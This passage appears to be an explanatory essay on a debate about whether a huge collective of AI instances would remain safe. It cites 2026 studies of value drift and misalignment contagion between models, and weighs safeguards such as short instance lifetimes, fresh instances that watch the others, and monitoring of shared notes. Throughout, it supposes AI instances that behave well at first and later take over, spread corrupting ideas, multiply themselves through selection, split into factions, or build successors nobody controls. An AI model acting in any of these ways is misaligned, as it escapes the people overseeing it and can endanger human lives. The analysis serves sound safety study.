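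One commenter thought this missed the point, comparing it to answering a warning about nuclear war by noting that the missiles could all land in the ocean. Matolcsi replied that a nearly impossible problem is different from one that is hard to solve while racing against others, and that the book didn't make clear which kind it was describing.

### Does good conduct carry over to a crowd?

Several commenters doubted that a collective of decent instances would itself be decent. One pointed out that billions of copies running at 100 times human speed are not "normal conditions". If an AI behaves well partly because it deals with people all day, it may behave differently when it meets a person a thousand times less often. Another commenter imagined an AI that learned to be nice at ordinary speed but to take over once it was part of a huge, fast collective. Matolcsi thought it would be hard for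 a human-level AI to keep such a strategy through training without its developers noticing, but agreed there was no principled way to rule it out.

The same critic pointed to transcripts in which AI models left to talk to each other soon turn to spirals, candles and the void. Matolcsi answered that those conversations have no structure or purpose, and suggested that fresh instances could join regularly, read only the last few messages, and warn or replace any instance that had strayed from the task.

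Ko and Geiping (2026) measured this kind of drift in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, using 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. When both debaters were instances of the same model, they tended to settle into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, their final texts were on average 24% closer together than the texts each produced when debating itself. Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way towards its partners' usual style, while GPT-4.1 nano moved two-thirds of the way.

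Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions rather than more extreme ones, while Grok kept a strong position. Ko and Geiping also cite an Anthropic finding that fits the critic's description better. In more than 90% of conversations between instances of Claude Opus 4, the two moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other, and finally to exchanging little more than symbols.

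A strange style doesn't necessarily mean bad values. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) tested for changes in character more directly, by running over 3,500 games in which three players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and giving one player a personality questionnaire before and after. The agreeableness score of Meta's Llama 3.3 fell by 17 percentage points when all three players had the same neutral instructions to compete, and by 32 points when one of the others had instructions to win by any means. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more willing to cooperate with other AI systems, and a Qwen model became less willing to manipulate people.

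Drift got worse when Chang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of repeating the original instructions at every turn. Llama's agreeableness fell by 46 points. It fell by only 6 points when they also reminded the model of traits it had shown before the game, such as treating others with kindness. Well-chosen reminders might therefore help a collective limit drift, but it would have to test them first.

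Other evidence suggests that many failures are present from the start. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) simulated about 4,000 conversations among 1,200 characters, each with values taken from a real person's answers to an international survey. Only 2–7% of the characters drifted much over repeated conversations, but more than half failed to express their assigned values from the outset. If this is typical, tests of single instances would catch most of the problems. Even so, if 2% of a billion instances drifted, that would be 20 million. The study mostly used older models playing a part, and an AI trained to have a certain character may be more stable.

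*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) lends some support to Matolcsi's case for short lifetimes. It reviews experiments in which models followed their instructions less closely as a conversation went on, in one case within eight rounds. But models like these would need a fresh start far more often than once a year.

### Ideas that spread and instances that multiply

Fresh instances may not be reliable guards. One commenter argued that a text that can corrupt one new copy can probably corrupt the next, so bringing in newcomers might favour whichever ideas most easily persuade them. Instances might also share useful ways of thinking that gradually change the goals of those who use them. Or older instances might reach new moral conclusions because they have held power and talked together for a long time, and newcomers might reach the same conclusions in the same position.

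Matolcsi was more hopeful, arguing that whatever kept the collective working on its tasks instead of drifting into strange conversations should also remind it of its commitments. New instances firmly committed to not killing people would join every month, and they would notice and intervene if part of the collective were building weapons to kill people.

Short lifetimes would stop a harmful idea if each instance that holds it persuades fewer than one other, on average, before it stops running. Suppose each believer persuades another instance every ten days on average. If instances run for 30 days, each believer persuades three others. Starting from one believer, the tenth round of persuasion then adds about 59,000 more. If instances run for only a week, each believer persuades 0.7 others on average and the idea dies out. But if believers can leave the idea in shared notes, it can persist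 after they have all stopped running. Banning such notes would protect the collective's values but also prevent short-lived instances from passing on what they have learned.

Another commenter expected evolution to take over, because instances that wanted more copies of themselves would make more. They would also design their successors, so their goals could change much faster than under natural selection. Suppose one instance in a million has this tendency and its line grows 10% faster than the others in each generation. If a generation lasts one year of an instance's own time, the line makes up half the population after about 145 generations, or about 17 months at 100 times human speed.

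This assumes that instances decide how many copies to make and that the copies inherit their makers' changes. If every new instance starts from the original weights and a fixed rule sets how many there are, the tendency can't build up in the weights. It could still build up in notes and tools, so the collective would have to watch those too.

### Factions and competitors

The commenter who warned of evolution expected people to die even if every step of Matolcsi's argument held, because the collective would break into warring factions. People who disagree about questions such as who should control a disputed territory would try to win over or retrain parts of the collective, and its members might come to disagree about the same questions. Large organisations also often produce results that none of their members want.

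Making the members more alike would reduce the risk of factions, but another commenter worried that identical minds would share the same blind spots, so even a well-meaning collective could make a catastrophic mistake that no member noticed. Matolcsi's varied filters might help, although they wouldn't change what the members had all learned in training. The differences that let one instance catch another's mistake could also lead to conflict between them.

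Part of Matolcsi's answer is to limit the collective to developing technology and protecting people, and let people decide what to do with the world. Its members would then have fewer large questions to fight over, but they could still build a more powerful AI that they couldn't control, as another commenter feared. Someone else in the discussion thought early AI systems might be more careful than people about this, because a misaligned successor would threaten them too.

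Matolcsi did not try to answer the objection about competition. The commenter who predicted factions accepted that frequent restarts could prevent evolution and organisational failure, but thought that anyone whose AI ran without restarts would win a conflict. Matolcsi agreed that developers were unlikely to wait years for a carefully governed collective to produce results. He thought they would probably build faster and smarter systems, and that the most efficient ones would probably be more unified and more dangerous. He conceded that this made his objection to the book "kind of irrelevant in practice".

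How much competition would weaken the precautions depends on how much they slow developers down and how far ahead the leading developer is. If separation, short lifetimes and human review together halved a collective's output, and every developer's output doubled every six months, the precautions would set a careful developer back six months. A developer with a year's lead would stay ahead of a rival that took no precautions, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind.
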